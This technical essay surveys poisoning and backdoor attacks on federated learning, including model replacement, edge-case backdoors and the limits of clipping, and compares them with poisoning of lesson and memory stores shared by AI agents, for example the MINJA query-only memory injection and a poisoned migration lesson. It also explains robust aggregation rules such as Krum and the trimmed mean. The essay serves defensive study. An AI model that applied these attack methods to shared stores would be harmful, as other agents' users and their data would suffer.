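# Poisoning and robust aggregation in federated learning, and what they teach about lesson stores shared by AI agents

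## Shared models and shared lesson stores

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines the changes and sends the new model back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of mobile phones, where what people type and photograph could improve the models on their devices but is often too private or too large to copy into a data centre.

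More recently, AI agents have begun to share what they learn as text. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by running commands, reading files or searching the web. After the task, it can write a *lesson*, a short rule, warning or procedure drawn from that session and meant to guide later ones. Other agents can read the lesson before they start a similar task. A *lesson store* is a shared collection of lessons from which many agents retrieve. The research literature more often calls lessons skills, insights or memories.

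In both federated learning and shared lesson stores, a central program combines contributions whose origin it cannot fully observe and sends the result to everyone. A bad contribution can therefore reach people who never dealt with its author. Researchers have studied this danger in federated learning for years and have proved that certain ways of combining contributions limit the damage under stated conditions. Lessons are text, but nearly all of that work concerns lists of numbers.

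### One round of federated averaging

The basic procedure in federated learning is federated averaging. The server holds the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output; write $\theta$ for all of them together. A round begins when the server broadcasts $\theta$ to the clients taking part. Each client $k$ then trains the model for a while on its own $n_k$ examples, which moves the parameters to $\theta_k$. It uploads the difference, $\Delta_k = \theta_k - \theta$. Finally the server adds the weighted mean of these differences to the old parameters:

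$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

So a client with more data has more influence. For example, a model might have a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples. Local training changes the parameter to 2.5, 1.9 and 2.2, so the clients upload changes of +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2. The server weights these by each client's share of the examples (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) and adds them to get 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.14, which makes the new parameter 2.14. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the server does the same sum for each one before starting the next round.

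Each client trains for some time before it uploads anything, so the clients and the server communicate less often. McMahan and colleagues measured 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than with synchronized stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of distributed training. They also called their procedure robust, meaning that it coped with clients whose data differ in kind and quantity, but all those clients were honest. The formula does not depend on how a client arrived at its $\Delta_k$, or on whether it trained at all.

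### The path of a lesson

A lesson passes through more stages than a model update does. Suppose a company runs several hundred coding agents for its software teams, all connected to one lesson store. One agent is asked to add a required "country" field to a table of customers through a database migration, which is a scripted change to a database's structure. The agent's first attempt fails because the customers already in the table have no country. The agent then takes a backup, adds the field as optional, fills in the existing rows and only then makes the field required. The migration succeeds, and the session ends.

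The next step is distillation. A language model, often the same one that did the work, reads the record of the session and writes a general rule: before adding a required field to a table that already holds rows, take a backup, add the field as optional, fill in the rows, then make it required. The rule leaves out the customers and their countries.

The agent sends the rule to the *curator*, the program or model that admits, merges and ranks lessons. Its role is like the server's role with model updates. The curator first decides whether to admit the rule. It may check only the format, or it may try the rule on test tasks. If it admits the rule, it merges it with another agent's earlier advice to run long migrations outside working hours. The two become a single entry, perhaps with both reworded. After several such merges, the entry may contain no sentence that any one agent wrote.

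Weeks later, an agent on another team has to change a table of orders. In the retrieval stage, the store finds the entry on migrations because it resembles the new task, and adds it to the agent's input. In the last stage, action, the agent uses its own access rights to follow the entry on a live database that the first agent never touched.

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *FederatedSkill*, traced a real rule along much the same path. Their agents had to draw up production plans, and an easy mistake was to count the first period's demand twice. A client running Qwen3.6-Plus wrote a rule against this in the first round, but tied it to one week. Two rounds later the same client replaced the week with "first period". In the seventh round a client running Kimi K2.5 used the rule to produce a correct 49-week plan. A Kimi agent that had only its own experience made that mistake on the same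 task. Across the nine tasks in the series, the agent with the shared lessons solved eight and the isolated one solved four.

### Poisoning, backdoors and Byzantine contributors

*Poisoning* means corrupting a shared model or a lesson store through contributions to it. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports experiments in which clients jointly trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Having 20% malicious clients was enough to make the shared model significantly less safe, and larger shares made it worse. Someone could poison the company's lesson store by adding an entry on migrations that leaves out the backup.

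The attacker does not have to write that entry. In some systems, users contribute records of their sessions, and a program on the server derives the lessons. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) examines attacks on these systems and gives three conditions for success: the attacker's sessions must enter the evidence the program uses, the program must treat the harmful pattern in them as reusable experience, and the resulting lesson must have a lasting harmful effect on behaviour. The second condition has no counterpart in a weighted mean, because averaging involves no inference from the inputs. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes poisoning through sessions that verifiably succeeded, so admitting only lessons from successful work would not by itself keep the attack out.

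A *backdoor* is harmful behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a chosen trigger. In a trained model, the trigger might be a rare phrase. A lesson can state its trigger as a plain condition. For example, an entry could give sound advice for every table except those with a certain name, so tests on other tables would not reveal the problem.

A *Byzantine contributor* is one whose contributions may be arbitrary, through fault or malice. The term goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which is about keeping computer systems working when some components give conflicting information to different parts of the system. In the paper's version of the problem, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of these officers, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send anything to anyone. All loyal lieutenants must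 obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Research on federated learning borrows the traitors from the Byzantine generals problem but gives them a different task to disrupt. The server needs a result that the traitors cannot move far from what the honest clients would have produced, and the clients do not need to agree on an order. This notion of a traitor is useful because it assumes nothing about motives or methods, so a proof that covers arbitrary contributions covers both a broken phone and a skilled attacker.

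*Prompt injection* is specific to language models and has no precursor in Lamport's paper. It is text in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction even though its user did not give it, such as a sentence planted in a web page that the agent opens. Developers generally want their agents to treat such text only as information. This is harder with a lesson store, because its purpose is to give the agent text written by other parties for the agent to follow.

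### What the existing systems exchange

Three systems from 2026 explicitly base their lesson stores on federated learning. They differ in what clients and the server send each other.

In FederatedSkill, a client sends the server a patch for its skill library. The patch contains new or rewritten files, a list of files to delete, a sentence explaining the change, and the score that the client's agent reached on the task. An agent on the server reads all clients' patches and prepares a personalized library for each client. With three clients running the same model, sharing raised the average success rate over 20 families of office and data tasks from 37.4% to 45.8%. The server's agent is instructed to favour adopting a patch whole if it comes with a perfect score. In the experiments an automatic checker awarded the score, but the server relies on the client to report it truthfully.

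*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows from version control, the software programmers use to track changes to code. Its clients share one skill document. Each uploads a "commit" containing a few edits to named rules and a summary of the failures that prompted them. A privacy filter checks the commit before it leaves the client. The server merges the edits into a candidate document, which the clients test on their own tasks. The server publishes the candidate only if the average score they report is no lower than before. With ten clients, three active in each round, the shared document beat isolated learning in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points.

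In their prompts, Lan and colleagues let the merging model drop an edit only if it duplicates another or is structurally invalid. They tell the agent that carries out the tasks that the skill document is its "only guidance" and that nothing else in the conversation overrides it. A harmful edit that passed the test on the clients' tasks would therefore have the same authority over the agent as any other admitted edit.

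In *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), agents upload short accounts of the reasoning that solved a task, without the task itself. The server groups these accounts, looks for recurring techniques, and writes a library of general insights that goes back to every agent. One account may contribute to several insights, and an insight from one subject may apply to another. For example, a habit of checking conditions, drawn from work on impossibility theorems, helped an agent with a chemistry question. Yao and colleagues compare their method with federated learning, with reasoning accounts replacing model updates, a prompted language model replacing the mean, and the library replacing the shared model. They report an average gain of 11.9 percentage points over agents working alone, across everyday office tasks and questions from several academic fields.

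Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, give the comparison a mathematical form. They describe an agent by five components: its policy (the model or prompt that chooses actions), memory, tools, means of evaluating its work, and structured knowledge, which includes skills. An update from client $k$ has one block for each component $c$, and any block may be empty. The decisive line states what a block can be:

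$$\Delta_k^{c} \in \mathbb{R}^{d_c} \cup \Sigma^{*} \cup \mathcal{G}.$$

A block is a list of $d_c$ numbers, a string of text, or a structure such as a graph or a set of rules. Federated averaging is the special case in which every client sends only numbers, for the policy, and the server takes their weighted mean. If a block can be a string, the server also has to merge text.

In the systems above, a language model merges the contributions. Yang, Kou and their co-authors note that with shared memory the coordinator therefore becomes an agent itself. A weighted mean is computed the same way whatever the numbers represent, but a language model reads the contributions it merges, so a sentence in one of them may act as prompt injection and affect how the model treats the rest. They also observe that a shared tool description is an instruction to every agent that reads it, and conclude that aggregation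 must also resist malicious contributions. They offer no method for this and leave robust aggregation, which is designed to stay near the honest result when some contributions are arbitrary, to future research.

### What nobody has tested in these systems

None of the three systems was tested against malicious clients in its own published experiments. For FederatedSkill, Yang and colleagues state that they assume a trusted federation and leave poisoned patches to later work. Lan and colleagues do not include malicious clients among the five limitations they list for FedSkillGit. Yao and colleagues tested what happens when agents contribute mistakes and, for privacy, whether an outsider could reconstruct an agent's task from its upload.

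Yao and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek V4 Flash the unedited reasoning accounts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its score on ClawEval, a set of agent tasks that had not been used to produce the accounts, fell from 56.5 to 43.9. When the server first distilled the accounts into a library, the score rose to 69.4. Merging had evidently removed or outweighed many of the weaker model's errors, but it would be rash to expect the same with an attacker. A weak model's mistakes presumably vary between sessions, so a server that looks for recurring techniques will tend to pass over them. An attacker can repeat the same false point in session after session, and *When Experience Becomes Instruction* lists this consistency as one ingredient of its attack.

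Honest contributions can do harm too. In one FederatedSkill run, a client contributed a table of field names that had been right for earlier tasks, and the server sent it to the Kimi client. The table had no entry for a later task about data-centre hardware, so the Kimi agent fell back on generic names and failed. The Qwen client, which had never received the table, took the names from the task description and passed.

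A designer who wants to protect the company's lesson store might therefore turn to federated learning for a defense. Theorems in that field typically guarantee that the combined result stays close to the honest one as long as the number of Byzantine clients does not exceed a certain limit. It is unclear what "close" would mean for the entry on migrations, since a version without the backup differs from the sound one by only a few words. It is also unclear how to count contributors when one team runs fifty agents from the same instructions. A guarantee carries over to a lesson store only if its assumptions about the contributions and their authors still hold when the contributions are text that other agents read and act on.

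## What a single malicious contributor can do

The influence of one contribution is the change it makes to the shared result while every other contribution stays the same. In federated averaging it follows directly from the formula. If client $k$ uploads $\Delta_k'$ in place of its honest update $\Delta_k$, the new model moves by

$$\frac{n_k}{n}\,(\Delta_k' - \Delta_k).$$

The client's share of the data, $n_k/n$, shrinks this change, but nothing limits the difference in the brackets. In the earlier example with one parameter, an honest round moved it from 2.0 to 2.14. Suppose the client with 100 of the 1,000 examples is malicious and wants the parameter to be 5.0. The other two clients add 0.09 between them, so the malicious client needs a weighted contribution of 2.91 and uploads +29.1. If it does not know what the others will send, it can ignore them and upload +30, which gives 5.09.

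### Model replacement

A larger number of clients only changes the factor. With 100 equally weighted clients, an attacker who wants the shared model to become $X$ uploads $100(X-\theta)$, and the server computes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{100}\Big(100(X-\theta) + \sum_{\text{others}}\Delta_k\Big) = X + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{\text{others}}\Delta_k .$$

Late in training the honest updates are small and largely cancel out, so the new model is almost exactly $X$. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) called this attack "model replacement" and tested it on two tasks. The first was classifying small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, with 100 clients. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with some unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. The second was predicting the next word in posts by about 80,000 Reddit users. The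 attacker wanted a chosen word to follow a chosen phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks.

Immediately after a single malicious client took part in one round, the shared model gave the attacker's answer on almost 100% of the backdoor inputs, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then weakened at a rate that depended on the trigger. A client that trained on the same mislabelled examples but did not scale its update failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

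An attacker who controls several clients gets more chances to take part in training. With 8 of the 80,000 Reddit clients, model replacement reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor. Without scaling its updates, the attacker needed far more clients for a similar effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the number at 400 in their introduction, but at 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, in their results.

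Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied one malicious client among 10 or 100. In their main example, the attacker wanted the model to label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The client trained towards the wrong label and multiplied its update by the inverse of its weight in the aggregation, which meant multiplying by ten in a group of ten. After the third round, the shared model was highly confident that the sandal was a sneaker, and it still learned to classify other clothing well. When the client instead added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to its training data and did not boost its update, the attack had no effect.

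Bhagoji and colleagues point out that Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model replacement attack does not work until training has nearly converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that Bhagoji and colleagues' boosting attack needs the malicious client in every round, because the model otherwise loses the backdoor. Model replacement also requires the attacker to know the scaling factor, or to find it by raising it from round to round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) accordingly rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic.

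### Backdoors and general damage

The attacks so far are all targeted, meaning the attacker wants wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and good answers everywhere else. An untargeted attack tries to make the whole model worse, which is easier to detect because the server can test the model on ordinary examples and see its accuracy fall. With a backdoor, the server does not know which inputs to test.

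Bhagoji and colleagues note that research on Byzantine clients mostly assumed an attacker who wants to make the trained model useless. A proof that training converges to an accurate model does not rule out a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor can also be accurate.

Lesson stores can suffer both kinds of harm. If an entry made every database migration fail, the company's engineers would probably find it within days. An entry that leaves out the backup step does no visible harm until a migration goes wrong for some other reason.

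### Limiting the size of updates

Scaling by 100 produces a very large update, which suggests a simple defense. The server can measure the length, or norm, of each update and shrink any that exceeds a limit $M$:

$$\Delta_k \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M)} .$$

Norm clipping scales any update longer than $M$ down to length $M$, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. With 30 equally weighted clients in a round, no client can move the model by more than $M/30$ in that round.

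In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain people's sevens as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, unlike in the experiments on model replacement. But the attacker had the advantage of knowing $M$ and taking part in every round.

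In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had a norm below 2. Clipping updates to a norm of 3 therefore left nearly all honest updates unchanged, and it stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack by itself, but adding a little random noise to the clipped updates helped. Sun and colleagues also found that the attack weakened once fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, even without a defense.

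Clipping worked less well on other data. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found that it cut a backdoor's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, but that backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still had about 60 to 70% accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier tried clipping with noise on their word-prediction task, but settings strict enough to defeat the backdoor also made the model much worse at the task. A tight limit does little harm to the model only when honest clients rarely need to send large updates.

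### Rare inputs

Clipping limits what a client can do in one round, but a patient attacker can act over many rounds. The main obstacle is then that honest clients keep correcting the model. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) avoided this by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely have. They call a set of examples a *p-edge-case* set if each input in it has a nonzero probability of at most $p$, for some small $p$. One such set consisted of photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, and the attacker trained the model to label them as trucks.

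In the stronger version of the attack, the client keeps its update within the server's size limit throughout training, so clipping doesn't change it. Across five image and text tasks, backdoors of this kind succeeded when 0.5 to 1% of clients were malicious. When an attacker took part in one round out of ten, carefully tuned versions defeated every defense Wang and colleagues tried, including clipping. Less frequent attacks took longer but succeeded if training went on long enough.

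A theorem in the same paper gives a reason why small updates can be enough. It concerns models that give wrong answers when someone slightly alters their inputs, a weakness common in neural networks. Under a technical condition on layer $l$ of the network, there is a backdoor that changes the layer's parameters $W_l$ by no more than

$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l},$$

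where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the alteration that fools the model, $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of targeted inputs, and $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the layer's activations, which is large when the layer represents different inputs in clearly different ways. The bound does not show that a backdoor fits under any particular limit $M$. It does mean that a model which is easy to fool with small alterations may also need only a small push to acquire a backdoor.

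The attack was less successful on all five tasks when Wang and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare inputs, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the copies. In practice, a defender cannot rely on this weakness because the attacker chooses the inputs and will prefer those nobody else has.

Stricter filters also exclude honest clients with unusual data. Krum, one of the defenses tested, has the server keep only the update closest to its neighbours. It never selected the honest clients whose data included correctly labelled Southwest planes.

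Later work has not settled how well clipping protects against backdoors. In *FTA* (2023), clipping still weakened older attacks, but it had much less effect on an attack designed to work with small updates. *DOPA* (2025) returned to backdoors planted by a single client and included clipping among the defenses it tested.

### One lesson among thousands

Lesson stores that keep their entries separate do not average them. An agent reads only the few that best match its task. The chance that a poisoned lesson affects a given task is

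$$\Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved}),$$

and neither factor contains a division by the number of contributors. Other lessons matter only if they match the task better and take the available places.

If the company's store holds 10,000 lessons, each would count for one ten-thousandth of an equally weighted mean. But the store retrieves three lessons at a time, and if the entry without the backup is among the three best matches for a migration, the agent reads all of it. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) uses a shared memory in which a team's agents receive each record as a verbatim account, under a heading that presents it as a verified success. The poisoned lesson also does not have to be large or extreme. Leaving out the backup makes the entry shorter, so a length limit, the obvious counterpart to clipping, would not catch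 it.

But the same entry has no effect on an agent drafting a press release, because the store does not retrieve it for that task. Its author cannot multiply it by 100 to reach more tasks. They can submit many copies, but *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack that needed hundreds of stored copies would fail against a store that removes duplicates.

Unlike a malicious client in federated learning, a lone contributor to a lesson store can have full effect on a matching task without scaling anything or knowing how many other contributors there are. But a lesson changes behaviour only on the tasks that retrieve it, whereas the client can replace every parameter of a model that everyone uses.

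Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, offer a way to measure this second half. They inserted a poisoned text once into something an agent read, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. They recorded separately whether the text entered the agent's memory, whether later tasks retrieved it, and whether the agent acted on it. Their task-level *behavioral reach* is the fraction of later tasks on which the agent does what the attacker wanted. For text, this is a reasonable equivalent of the influence of one model update. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Each memory served a single agent, so the results don't show how far one lesson spreads among many users.

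### Planting records through ordinary queries

An attacker also has to get a lesson into the store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user may be able to do this just by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, assumes that all users of an agent share one memory, and that the attacker cannot edit it directly or change what other users ask. *MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants that fit the assumption of shared memory because they extract facts from a shared conversation, so any member's messages can influence the answers everyone else gets.

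MINJA is designed to make an agent substitute one thing for another when another user mentions the first. In a medical system, for example, the agent would fetch patient B's records when asked about patient A. The attacker words their queries so that the agent itself produces the false reasoning behind this substitution and stores it as experience. When someone later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves the stored entries as examples and follows them. In the setting that Dong and colleagues describe, feedback from the user who asked the question helps decide whether the agent keeps an entry, so an attacker could give favorable feedback on their own.

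The tests covered three kinds of agent, which retrieved between three and five records per query. Each setting had nine pairs of confused items. For each pair, the attacker had 10 or 15 queries, mixed at random with 30 or 50 from honest users. *Injection success* is the share of the attacker's queries for which the agent produced the false reasoning. *Attack success* is the share of later queries about the victim item that led to that reasoning.

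| Task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, confused patients (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, confused medicines (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping (Webshop) | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping (Webshop) | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% |

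On average, injection succeeded 98.2% of the time and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. Like a backdoor, the attack mostly had little effect on other queries. Performance on them fell by less than two percentage points with hospital records and shopping, but by ten on exam questions.

The attacker in these experiments was one user but made 15 of the 65 queries, nearly a quarter of the traffic. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of honest queries while keeping the attacker's fixed. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9% with 25 honest queries to 31.1% with 100, probably because questions about different patients are similar and the honest records were retrieved instead of the poisoned ones. In online shopping it hardly changed, from 98.9% to 97.8%. Honest contributions can therefore protect a store by crowding out bad ones, but only where they match the same queries. A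 store with thousands of entries might resist better, depending on how many concern the attacker's subject. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) has since examined the attack under more realistic conditions.

Some lesson stores do not use retrieval. In FedSkillGit, every agent reads the whole shared skill document, whatever its task. A harmful rule that gets into the document therefore reaches every agent at once, as a replaced model would, and the attacker does not have to guess what other people will ask.

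## Robust aggregation rules and what they assume

Federated averaging is a linear rule because it adds up the clients' updates with fixed weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that every linear rule with nonzero weights lets a single client dictate the output, so a robust rule has to be nonlinear. Norm clipping is nonlinear but treats each update on its own, while the rules below compare the updates with one another.

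A small example shows how the aggregation rules differ. Suppose each client sends one number, all clients count equally, and the server receives 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100. The first four are honest and their mean is 1.0, but the mean of all five is 20.8. From here on, $n$ is the number of contributions and $f$ is the largest number that may be Byzantine, so here $n=5$ and $f=1$.

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the largest fraction of arbitrary contributions it tolerates before an attacker can move its output without limit. The mean has a breakdown point of zero. No rule that follows the honest contributions can reach one half, because if half the clients send values near 1 and the other half send values near 100, the server cannot tell which half is honest. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes $f < n/2$ throughout, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are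 dishonest.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the $n$ values that the clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one. In the example it is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the last client had sent a million. As long as $n > 2f$, there are too few malicious values to occupy the middle and every position on one side of it, so the median equals an honest value or lies between two. Its breakdown point is just under one half.

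The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* removes the largest and the smallest $\beta$ fraction of the values for each parameter and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U} x ,$$

where $U$ is the set of remaining values. With $\beta = 0.2$ the server drops 0.9 and 100 and gets $3.1/3 \approx 1.03$. This is a little above the honest mean because an honest low value went out together with the malicious high one. The rule tolerates a fraction $\beta$ of malicious clients, so the server has to know an upper limit on $f/n$. The median doesn't need this information.

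Yin and colleagues' theorems concern clients that send gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a change in the parameters alters the model's error. Each client holds $s$ examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is Byzantine. If the server sets $\beta$ close to $\alpha$, training with the trimmed mean reaches an error of order

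$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors, for a well-behaved class of problems (those with strongly convex losses). The factor $1/\sqrt{s}$ is the random variation in a single client's gradient. Inside the brackets, $\alpha$ is the harm from malicious clients and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is what remains of the random variation after averaging. Yin and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can achieve a better order. The median has an additional error of order $1/s$, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. On the other hand, its theorem allows gradients with more extreme values.

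They also tested both rules on handwritten digits spread over 40 machines. Two of the machines trained on reversed labels, with 0 in place of 9, 1 in place of 8 and so on, which made their gradients wrong but not unusually large. A simple classifier reached 88.0% accuracy without the attack. Under attack, it reached 76.8% with the mean, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The attack was not designed to evade either rule.

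### Krum

Aggregating each parameter separately can produce a result unlike any client's update. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, instead returns one of the clients' updates. The conference version of their paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), argues that Krum was the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for this kind of training.

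Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers working together can defeat the obvious rule of picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose the client that sent 100 has an accomplice, who joins the example as a sixth client and sends 20.8. The 100 has pulled the mean of the six numbers away from the honest values, to exactly 20.8. The mean always minimises the total squared distance, so the server picks the accomplice's update.

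Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. Each update $x_i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $x_i$. The server returns the update with the lowest score and breaks ties by taking the client with the smallest identifier. In the original example, each score covers $5-1-2 = 2$ neighbours:

| Contribution | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
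|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.0 (either one) | the other 1.0, and 0.9 or 1.1 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 9,781.21 + 9,801 = 19,582.21 |

Krum therefore returns 1.0.

Krum's proof requires $n \geq 2f+3$, which ensures that at least one of the $n-f-2$ neighbours in each update's score is honest, even if $f$ of them are malicious. Five updates are too few to tolerate two attackers. If the server receives 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 100 and 100 and sets $f=2$, each score covers a single neighbour. The two copies of 100 score zero, the best honest score is 0.01, and Krum returns 100. The median of the same numbers is 1.1. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour in each score and needs only $n > 2f$. That version would return 1.0 here.

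Krum may still pick a malicious update, but only one whose score is at least as good as every honest client's, which means that it lies close to honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues deduced that the output points, on average, roughly in the direction of the true gradient, provided that

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert .$$

Here $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient $g$, and $\eta$ depends on the number of clients and attackers. For five clients and one attacker, $\eta$ is about 4.2. For 100 clients and 20 attackers it is about 36, so the condition holds only if the typical deviation is less than 1/36 of the gradient's length. Gradients shrink as the model improves, so the condition eventually fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is at most $\eta$ times as long as the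 typical honest deviation. Within that region, attackers may be able to use the variation among honest updates to bias the result.

Krum uses one update and throws away the rest. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example, $m=4$ gives exactly the honest mean, 1.0. Practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum, but nobody proved it robust until Bareilles and colleagues did in 2026.

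### Geometric median and Bulyan

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all contributions:

$$\arg\min_v \sum_i \lVert v - x_i \rVert .$$

Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the mean. The geometric median leaves the distances unsquared, so a distant contribution pulls on the result no harder than a nearby one. For single numbers it equals the ordinary median, so it gives 1.0 in the example. Its breakdown point is also just under one half. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *SpectralKrum* that if the honest updates form several groups, the geometric median may be a compromise that suits none of them.

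Krum measures distance over all parameters together, so it can miss a large change to one parameter among ordinary differences in millions of others. Bulyan addresses this by applying Krum repeatedly to choose $n-2f$ candidates, then taking their coordinate-wise trimmed mean. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) offers Bulyan as an option where attackers may concentrate on a few parameters. It requires $n \geq 4f+3$, which lowers the tolerable share of attackers to just under a quarter. The five contributions in the example would be too few to tolerate even one attacker.

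### How far the result may be from the honest mean

A breakdown point only rules out unlimited damage. The definition that Bareilles and colleagues call the currently accepted one also limits the size of the error. Allouah and colleagues introduced it in 2023. A rule $F$ is *$(f,\kappa)$-robust* if, for any contributions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 ,$$

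where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the contributions in $S$. If $S$ is the set of honest clients, the left side is the squared error and the sum on the right is the variance of the honest contributions. The error that the definition permits therefore grows in proportion to the spread of the honest contributions. The inequality has to hold for every possible $S$ because the server doesn't know who is honest.

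For the trimmed mean, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, give

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

which is 8/3 in the example. The honest values have a variance of 0.005, so the trimmed mean may be wrong by up to $\sqrt{8/3 \times 0.005} \approx 0.12$. Its actual error is 0.03. If the honest clients had sent 0, 1, 1 and 2 instead, with ten times the spread, the limit would be 1.2.

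The limit is much weaker if an honest client is the outlier. Suppose the client that sent 100 is honest but has unusual data, and the client that sent 0.9 is malicious. The honest mean is now 25.8, and the trimmed mean of 1.03 is off by almost 25. The guarantee still holds, because in this case it allows an error of up to 70.

Some error is unavoidable. Suppose four clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the four zeros are honest, they have no spread, and the rule must return exactly 0. But the 1 may be honest and one of the zeros malicious, in which case the honest mean is 0.25 and the squared error from returning 0 is one third of the honest variance. Generalizing this argument gives $\kappa \geq f/(n-2f)$ for every rule, and this minimum grows without limit as $f$ approaches half of $n$.

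Allouah and colleagues compared the rules with this minimum. Their formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers for 100 clients show how each rule's coefficient changes with the number of attackers but can't be used to rank the rules.

| Rule | $\kappa$, with $r = f/(n-2f)$ | 5 attackers | 40 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.11 | 9 |
| Geometric median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.11 | 9 |
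| Krum | $1+r$ | 1.06 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | $r(1+r)$ | 0.06 | 6 |
| Minimum for any rule | $r$ | 0.06 | 2 |

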